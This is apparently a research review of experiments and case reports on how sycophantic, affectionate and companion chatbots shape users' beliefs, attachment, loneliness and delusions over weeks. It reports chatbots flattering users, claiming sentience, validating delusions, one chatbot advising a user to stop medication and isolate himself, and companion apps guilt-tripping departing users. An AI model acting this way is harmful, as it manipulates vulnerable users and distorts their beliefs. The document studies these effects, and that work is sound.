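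Ordinary chatbots may affect people differently from chatbots instructed to flatter. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and which policies to support. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice. The standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, and it offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic reduced this effect but did not leave people further apart than having no conversation.

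Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict this result, and 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the most likely explanation is that even a biased answer contains useful information the person had missed. They also point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Premise 2 therefore has good support for strongly sycophantic chatbots, but the first conversation with an ordinary one may move people away from their initial view.

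The twentieth conversation about a topic may affect people differently from the first. Someone facing a new decision has a lot to learn about it. But a woman who discusses the same quarrel every evening will soon have heard most of what a chatbot can infer from her account, while the chatbot can keep agreeing with her. If new information weakens people's leanings and agreement strengthens them, agreement could start to outweigh information as the information runs out. An experiment with one conversation per topic cannot show whether this happens.

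### How can researchers hold a tendency fixed?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model invites the user to treat it as a companion. Such a model jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, produced this behaviour by changing the model's internal processing rather than by instructing it, because users can often talk a model out of an instruction.

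A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to inspection, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it.
2. They trained a list of numbers, the steering vector *v*. Adding *v* to the activations makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the other reply more likely.
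3. During conversations, they replaced the activations *h* at layer 31 with *h* + λ*v*.

The number λ controls how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. The experiments used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (very affectionate). In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

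When simulated users asked for a different manner, for instance by telling the model to act more like a tool, strongly steered models also moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points. Steering therefore produces something close to a pure disposition, with the same influence in every conversation. It did not isolate affection completely, because the average score on sycophancy tests also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the main experiments used.

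In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose how strong the tendency was and whether each person discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy. They also randomly gave half of the participants a chatbot with summaries of their earlier conversations, while the rest started afresh each day. A second experiment gave 1,506 other people a single session and questioned them again about a month later.

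The random assignment of memory bears directly on the inability argument, because a chatbot that starts afresh each day has no record of how far it has moved someone. Memory made no difference to how much people enjoyed the conversations or to their wellbeing, and its other effects were mostly small or absent. People did notice it, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Some of the training examples for the steering vector concerned the model's goals, so the vector may have changed more than the model's manner.

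### Four weeks with an affectionate chatbot

People enjoyed the affectionate chatbots most at the beginning. After the first conversation, they rated models with a positive λ 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than models with a negative λ. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the affectionate models and warmed to the distant ones. They never found the affectionate models more helpful. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences after single interactions, when affection is most appealing.

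To measure attachment, participants were asked every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Users of affectionate models scored six points higher on average over the month. Sadness grew in every group, and it grew faster with more affectionate models. Based on the published estimates, the gap between the affectionate and distant models widened by roughly 0.9 points a week. But the rise across all groups came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the end of the study more than the number of conversations.

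Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, because people sometimes pursue an experience more as they enjoy it less, with addiction as the extreme case. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individuals and found that 23% of participants grew sadder at the end of each week while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that one additional person would show the pattern for every 23 who used an affectionate model instead of a distant one. The estimate was one in 11 when they compared affectionate models discussing emotional topics with distant models discussing policy. These figures are less clinical than they sound, because the researchers classified people by the direction of their trends and counted even tiny changes.

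The only measure of attachment that did not rely on self-report was whether participants chose to say goodbye. At the end, they could finish immediately or spend extra time on a farewell conversation, and 44% chose the farewell. Moderately affectionate models received the most farewells. Overall, though, the affectionate and distant models did not differ significantly, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

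Affectionate models improved people's mood more than distant ones did immediately after a conversation, but this improvement shrank over time. Over the month, they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. Together with the falling enjoyment, this lack of benefit fits the definition of dependence used here, though the dependence is mild, at an average of six points out of 100.

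Most of the effects peaked at λ = 0.5 and were weaker at λ = 1. Very strong affection seems to put people off, so a developer who tones down an extremely affectionate chatbot could make people more attached to it. To see where commercial chatbots stand, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, more than halfway from the unaltered Llama model to the setting with the strongest effects. This comparison relies on GPT-4.1's scores and includes no models released in 2026.

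### Did twenty conversations do more than one?

After the four weeks, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI systems are actually conscious, have feelings and are self-aware. Most thought not, but users of affectionate models scored 4.93 points out of 100 higher on this belief than users of distant ones. In the single-session experiment, the difference a month later was 0.88 points and not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published p-values puts the two estimates at least 2.2 standard errors apart, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Kirk and colleagues take the difference between the experiments as a sign that a general belief about AI changes only with repeated interaction.

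These numbers could have come about in two ways, however. In one, every conversation adds about 0.35 points and 3% of the total fades each day, the rate estimated earlier from experiments on political persuasion. After twenty weekday conversations, the total would be 4.9 points. A single conversation would leave 0.14 points after a month, too little for a study of this size to detect.

The other possibility is that the first conversation raises the belief by nearly five points at once, later conversations only keep it there, and most of the effect fades within a month of the last one. Participants in the four-week experiment answered on the final day, while those in the single-session experiment answered a month after their conversation. The researchers did not ask the single-session group these questions on the day of the conversation, or the four-week group a month after they had stopped.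 Without one of those measurements, nobody can tell whether the effect builds up over weeks or appears at once and then fades.

The researchers also did not assign people to the two experiments at random, although they recruited everyone from the same pool. Random assignment within each experiment makes its comparison of affectionate and distant models reliable, but it does not make comparisons between the experiments reliable. The same caution applies to two other results. Interest in seeking AI companionship in future was 5.83 points higher with affectionate models after four weeks, and a non-significant 1.29 points higher a month after a single session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

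### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement more directly. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no assigned chatbot or held 12 conversations with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. All the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o and started each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Participants chose from 16 topics in which uncritical approval could do harm because a person was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

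The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the user's views. The neutral one presented several perspectives, and a second call to the model then removed any validating language from its replies. Many commercial chatbots are probably more agreeable than the neutral one, so switching from a commercial chatbot to the sycophantic one might have a smaller effect than the experiment found.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. On average they still preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 points against 5.70. Both effects are small, at 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If we picked one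 person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

Satisfaction may have fallen because people compared other people with the chatbot. Those who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic chatbot the difference was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that explaining the same problem to someone close would take more effort, and to feel that they had already talked about it enough. The statistical link between the comparison and lower satisfaction is only suggestive, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood.

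The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility (*d* = 0.01), time spent with other people (*d* = −0.03), or how understood they felt by others. People with the sycophantic chatbot also did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person than people with the neutral one did, although Rathje and colleagues had found this effect after brief conversations.

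The most important null result for the Bayesian models is that participants' certainty did not rise over the three weeks. If agreement worked as those models assume, people should have grown steadily surer of their views. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot were surer than those whose chatbot challenged them, but no surer than those with the neutral one. This counts against premise 2, at least for the topics in the experiment. It is a weaker test of premise 3, because there were 16 topics and only 12 conversations. Unlike the woman in the example, who returns to the same accusation every evening, many participants probably moved from one subject to another, so confidence gained in a conversation about a friendship could not affect a later one about sleep.

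### Which differences lasted, and which grew?

An effect can level off early, leaving a lasting difference, or keep growing, depending on how much of it fades between sessions. The table compares affectionate with distant chatbots in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, and sycophantic with neutral chatbots in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

| Outcome | Experiment | Course over the weeks | Kind of difference |
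|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging | Kirk and colleagues | Fell from 11 points to 4 | Shrinking |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Kirk and colleagues | Narrowed each week | Shrinking |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | Kirk and colleagues | Widened slightly | Growing, with some doubt |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | Kirk and colleagues | About 14 points, with no significant trend after week one | Lasting |
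| Belief that AI is conscious | Kirk and colleagues | Measured only at the end | Unknown |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Ibrahim and colleagues | Rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot | Growing |
| Turning to AI instead of close people for advice | Ibrahim and colleagues | Appeared early and persisted | Lasting |
| Certainty about one's own view | Ibrahim and colleagues | No significant difference from neutral | None found |

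Only two of these outcomes show a growing difference, and the evidence for one is doubtful. The second, feeling understood, rose in one experiment and fell in the other. Affection and agreement may affect it differently. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed government policy, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to understand them. The measurements also don't match exactly, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked about feeling understood after every conversation, while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week.

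Some of the effects that grew most clearly over time came from the topic of conversation. In Kirk's experiment, people who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed policy, and the difference rose from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The difference in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts rose from 4.2 points to 9.3. These comparisons average over affectionate and distant models, so they show little about the effect of the chatbot's manner. But they show that some effects of daily conversation can build up over a month, and that an experiment of this size can detect the buildup.

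Effects may have accumulated early on even though the difference later stayed constant. Kirk and colleagues first asked participants whether the chatbot seemed like a friend after they had had five conversations with it. If half of a shift fades between sessions, as in one of the earlier calculations, five sessions bring the total almost to its limit. Weekly surveys would then show a flat line even though the first few conversations had built on one another. The flat line does rule out steady growth from the fifth conversation to the twentieth, which would make the reply to the inability argument most worrying.

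A difference that persists without growing can still do harm for as long as the person keeps using the chatbot. Someone who has come to prefer asking a chatbot over asking a friend may act on that preference every day. But the size of the harm then depends little on whether she has used the chatbot for two weeks or two months. Neither team questioned its long-term participants again after they stopped using the chatbot, so we don't know how long the differences would have lasted.

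### How far do these experiments resemble ordinary use?

Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes add up to only 100 to 200 minutes of conversation, far less than the fifteen hours someone would spend in a month of daily half-hour conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would intensify or level off over months or years.

Both teams paid people to return, but outside an experiment, anyone who tires of a chatbot can stop using it, which would limit its influence. Evidence on whether agreement keeps people coming back is mixed. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Cheng and colleagues also found that people were more willing to return to a chatbot that had endorsed their actions.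 But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed their extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the standard one and thought it less useful. People may want more agreement about a quarrel than about an investment, or they may like a moderate amount of agreement but dislike a larger amount, as they did with affection.

If the people who respond most strongly to a chatbot are also the ones who keep returning to it, the averages from these experiments would understate the effect on regular users. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find larger effects among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI advice. This is some evidence that no small, easily identified group is especially susceptible, at least among people who volunteer for online studies.

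### Beliefs about the world

Most of what changed in the two long experiments concerned the chatbot itself or the user's relationships. The belief that AI is conscious came closest to an opinion about the wider world, but it is a special case because the affectionate chatbots claimed to have emotions and experiences, which gave users evidence on that question. A similar shift in opinions about vaccines, or about a brother's honesty, would need a different cause.

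Experiments on political and moral beliefs have the opposite limitation, since their chatbots usually have a position to defend or a change to bring about. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a two-wave experiment in which GPT-4.1 took on a partisan identity and a stance on an issue the participant cared about. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had instructions to push each person's moral rating towards the middle of the scale without revealing the direction. The weekly debates in Talk2AI have the same limitation. These designs can show how persuasion fades or repeats, but they don't test an agreeable chatbot, which starts from whatever the user already thinks.

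No published experiment appears to have had people talk to a consistently agreeable chatbot for several weeks while tracking their factual or political beliefs. Kirk and colleagues collected some related data by asking people how much they supported a policy before and after each conversation about it, and by running weekly persuasion tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable donations. They plan to publish the persuasion task results separately. The chatbot always argued for the policy, so the support ratings concern repeated advocacy rather than agreement. They could still show whether people become easier to persuade as they grow attached to a chatbot.

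Attachment might also affect beliefs indirectly. In the Bayesian models, facts from other people protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. If the woman feels she has already talked about the quarrel enough, and that explaining it to her cousin would take effort, she may hear fewer of those facts. Ibrahim and colleagues found both feelings after a single conversation, but after three weeks they found no reduction in the time people spent with others. They did not measure whether participants still discussed the same problems with friends.

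## What does the evidence on companion chatbots and heavy users add?

In the experiments with affectionate and agreeable chatbots, people mostly talked for a few minutes at a time and stopped after three or four weeks. Research on people who use chatbots for months, including companion apps, which companies market as friends or partners, covers more serious harm. But it rarely isolates the effect of one tendency, such as flattery, and users usually decide how much to talk, so it is harder to tell what the chatbot caused.

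### Does more time with a chatbot make people worse off?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

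People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the month and socialised less. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and used it more compulsively. These links remained after the researchers accounted for each person's earlier scores.

However, participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. People who choose to use something a lot often differ from people who don't (self-selection). Loneliness may also lead to heavier use, rather than result from it (reverse causation). For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and therefore talk to the chatbot more. Accounting for how lonely she was on the first day would not remove this problem.

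Random assignment avoids both problems, but the evidence on the assigned chatbot versions is inconsistent. The March 2025 paper reports that people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. The abstract of another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The March analysis held daily use constant, although the assigned chatbot had itself changed daily use. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the professional voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Since people matched on daily use may differ in other ways, the finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on.

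The trial gives good evidence that a chatbot's design can change how long people talk to it. It doesn't show that the extra minutes do harm. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of use. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain why participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less during the month.

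### Three weeks with Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

This is evidence against large effects over three weeks, but the study could easily have missed small ones. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between them would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of sycophancy changed people's satisfaction with their social lives by roughly that much. Measuring the same people repeatedly makes such an effect somewhat easier to detect.

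Guingrich and Graziano also found that people in the Replika group who felt a stronger need for company tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, for example by attributing feelings or consciousness to it. Those who saw it as more human-like reported that it affected their dealings with family and friends more. The researchers suggest that the need for company leads people to humanise the chatbot, and that humanising it then affects their relationships.

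The measure of impact counted how far an answer was from neutral in either direction, so a greater impact could be a good one. The researchers also did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed. Someone who forms strong impressions of everything might both humanise the chatbot and report a large impact, without one causing the other. The steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues did randomly assign how affectionate the chatbot was, and found that affection made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious. That supports part of the causal chain, but no trial has yet shown that this belief changes how people treat their families.

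### Does loneliness come before the chatbot or after it?

Questioning the same people repeatedly can give some evidence about the order of events. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to see whether using chatbots socially predicted later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicted later use.

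Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They think loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make it worse, but they call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

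The two measures may capture different things, since a feeling of isolation could change within months while someone's sense of belonging stays the same. The first result could also be a chance finding, because exploratory analyses give researchers many opportunities to find one. A follow-up study makes simple reverse causation less likely, but it can't rule out a third cause. For example, a person who has just moved to a new city might start using a chatbot in the first month but not fully feel the isolation until the sixth.

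Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use explained more. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Nor can it show whether these people would have been less lonely without the chatbot, because all of them were already regular users.

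The longest comparison comes from Aalto University in Finland. According to the university's article *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, researchers compared nearly 2,000 Replika users with similar people, using the Replika users' public Reddit posts from a year before they first mentioned using the app to a year after. After that first mention, the Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts, and increasingly concerned their relationships. The paper, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), describes its assessment as "based on causal inference", meaning statistical methods that try to isolate an effect without random assignment.

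These methods can match users on their past posts, but not easily on what made them start using Replika when they did. In interviews with 18 users of AI companions, participants often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. If someone downloads Replika in the week her marriage ends, her posts over the following year may become sadder because of the divorce rather than the chatbot. The bias could also go the other way. People who start at their lowest point would probably recover somewhat without any help, so a chatbot could slow their recovery and still appear harmless.

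Average results may also be a poor guide to the heaviest users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated tools to analyse over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. OpenAI, which took part in this research, could therefore find that its typical user was unaffected even if a few people became very attached. But this finding doesn't show that the chatbot made those people emotional, since emotional people may seek it out.

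### How do companion apps respond when users try to leave?

Chatbots can also affect how much people use them by what they say when a user leaves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether they used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

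The rate of emotional pressure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it.

To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

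| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave because it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

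People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups that received pressure. Many people were also just being polite. Among a sample of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect doesn't depend on a bond built up over time.

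The experiments measured a few extra minutes on one occasion, and it is unknown whether the tactics bring people back the next day. Some might drive people away. In a further experiment, people who read the plea or the description of physical restraint said they would be much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint that there was more to say did not have this effect, although people recognised it as manipulative. A company that wanted to keep users for weeks would therefore have a reason to prefer the hint.

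### Is a retention tactic the chatbot's tendency or the company's plan?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the apps came to reply this way. A developer may have instructed the app to give departing users a reason to stay, or the company may have trained the model on how long people keep talking. It is also possible that nobody intended the behaviour. Character.ai, for example, offers millions of user-created characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way.

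A scripted tactic is part of the company's plan to keep its users, and the model is only following an instruction. The tactic isn't a disposition, because it doesn't come from training. If the company trains the model to retain users, the model acquires a disposition, and the company may still have a plan. An app's business model alone doesn't determine how often it puts emotional pressure on users. Five of the six apps sell premium features, yet their rates of emotional pressure ranged from 13.5% to 59%.

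In every case the chatbot only needs to recognise that the user is saying goodbye. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations for each test, so the apps could not have been following up on earlier sessions. To find out whether a tactic comes from the app's instructions or the model's training, a developer could run the same model without those instructions. If the emotional pressure disappears, removing an instruction should be enough to fix it, whereas a trained tendency may require further training.

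A company's deliberate tactics for keeping users can increase a chatbot's influence on their beliefs, even if nobody planned that influence, because each extra conversation is another opportunity for the chatbot to agree with them.

### When conversations end in delusion

The most alarming evidence concerns people who developed delusions, fixed beliefs that don't yield to contrary evidence, while using a chatbot intensively. Researchers at King's College London reviewed 17 such cases from media reports. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, they found three common themes. People believed they had discovered a hidden truth about reality, that the AI was sentient or divine, or that they shared a romance or another deep bond with it. They showed clear delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of chronic psychotic illnesses such as schizophrenia.

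The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, collected a larger set of reports through its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them from August 2025 to February 2026. About half came from the users themselves and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had clearly validated the beliefs. The most common delusional theme was that AI is conscious. Many people had become isolated or lost relationships or jobs, and four reports described a death by suicide.

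These harms could matter to a safety case even if they are rare. The reports also fit a slow process, since the median duration of use was 12 months among the 64 people for whom it was known. But long use before a delusion doesn't prove that the effects accumulated, because almost any illness that begins in a regular user will follow a long period of use.

Individual cases often have several possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises the case of a man with no reported history of mental illness who came to believe he was living in a simulation. His chatbot advised him to stop taking prescribed medication and to cut off other people. He had also been through a breakup and was emotionally fragile. In another case, a 26-year-old woman came to believe that a chatbot could digitally resurrect her dead sibling. She had recently slept too little and resumed taking a stimulant. In both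 cases the chatbot may have strengthened or shaped the delusion without being its only cause, or even a necessary one.

Case reports can show that a chatbot repeatedly validated a delusion while the person became more convinced of it, but not what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. A case would be stronger evidence if the person recovered after giving up the chatbot and relapsed after returning to it, but the reports rarely include such detail. Morrin and colleagues found only eight that described recovery.

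### What do complete chat logs add?

Memories of a crisis are unreliable, so transcripts are better evidence of what the chatbot did. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled each message using a set of 28 codes, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers.

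In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, it claimed or implied that it was sentient. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to continue for more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

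Users can also carry a delusion from one conversation to the next. In the logs, one user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into several new conversations. This restored the earlier state without the chatbot needing to remember anything.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 users to ask who was influencing whom. If the chatbot only echoes the user, its messages should not help to predict what the user says next once we know what the user has already said. The researchers modelled the odds that a user's next message endorses a delusion as

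log-odds = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *α* is the user's baseline, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's own. Each delusional message raises the corresponding *z*, and the increase then fades with every turn. The weights *β* convert this influence into a change in the odds. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

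| Influence | Weight (*β*) | Turns until half has faded | Odds multiplied, on average, by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 |

The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average effect. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue, which suggests that its tendency to stay consistent may matter as much as its tendency to agree.

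This still doesn't prove causation. Both sides may keep endorsing a delusion because the conversation stays on the same topic, and this could appear in the model as influence. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could explain the pattern, and that the experiment needed to rule them out would be unethical.

The study also provides little evidence about carry-over from one day to the next. The researchers measured whether a message expressed a delusion, not whether the person believed it. The longest half-life is under three turns, so the chatbot's direct influence on what people write would be gone long before the next evening. But someone can stop talking about a belief for twenty messages and still hold it just as firmly. The logs therefore support the idea of a feedback loop within conversations, but they don't test premise 3.

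### Why do the cases give no rate?

To calculate how often chatbots cause delusions, we would need to know how many users developed one and how many of them would have developed one without a chatbot. The collections of cases provide neither number. People chose to send their stories to a support group, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. So we can't conclude from the 102 delusional reports among 185 that chatbots make half of their users delusional, or divide 102 by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users and conclude that the risk is negligible.

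According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to their symptoms. Some of these people were presumably ill before they used a chatbot, and others may have become ill for unrelated reasons. With so many users, we would expect many such people even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

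Reports of delusions also miss less dramatic harm. A woman might wrongly become certain that her brother cheated her. Because this is neither impossible nor bizarre, no clinician would diagnose a delusion from that belief alone, and she would have no reason to contact a support group. We can't use reports of severe cases to estimate how common ordinary false certainty is.

The timing of the cases is weak evidence about their causes. Among the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. The GPT-4o update came out in April, and Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations the same month. But more people were using chatbots by then, and the project began collecting these reports only in August, so people were more likely to report recent events. The update also lasted only a few days, so it can't directly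 explain harm that began in the summer.

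## Does unplanned influence push people in any particular direction?

One man in the case reports came to believe that he was living in a simulation, and one woman came to believe that a chatbot could resurrect her dead sibling. If chatbots strengthened both beliefs, they moved the two people in unrelated directions. This suggests an objection to premise 4, the claim that the total effect is large and harmful enough to matter. A catastrophe through manipulation, such as a stolen election or a sabotaged laboratory, seems to require moving many people, or a few well-placed ones, towards a chosen end, and a chatbot that agrees with everybody does not do that.

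Influence reinforces if it strengthens whatever each user already believes, and steers if it moves users towards the same view whatever they believed at first. According to the objection, a disposition can only reinforce, and steering requires a plan.

Unplanned influence can push people in a particular direction, because some of a chatbot's dispositions always push the same way. People also come to rely more on chatbots whatever they believe, which might make it easier to deliberately manipulate them later. And influence that drives people apart can do harm even if nobody chose what they ended up believing.

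### Is agreement even-handed?

If a chatbot reinforced everyone's views equally, opposing camps would move further apart while the population's average stayed the same, as in one of the Bayesian models. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) is consistent with this. Its estimated changes in political slant are in opposite directions for liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors, though each is tiny, about 0.003 on the paper's scale.

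But chatbots do not agree with everyone equally. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tested models in debates reconstructed from the website Debate.org and in controlled experiments. Several families of models gave way more readily to left-leaning users than to right-leaning users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement moves each left-leaning user one point further left and each right-leaning user half a point further right. If the two groups are the same size, the average moves a quarter of a point to the left, even though the chatbot only agreed with people. Further training on different political material could change which side the models favoured, so the direction may depend on what a developer happens to train on.

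### Writing assistants with an opinion

Other tendencies have a direction from the start. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

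People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, so they were not just accepting text to finish sooner. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

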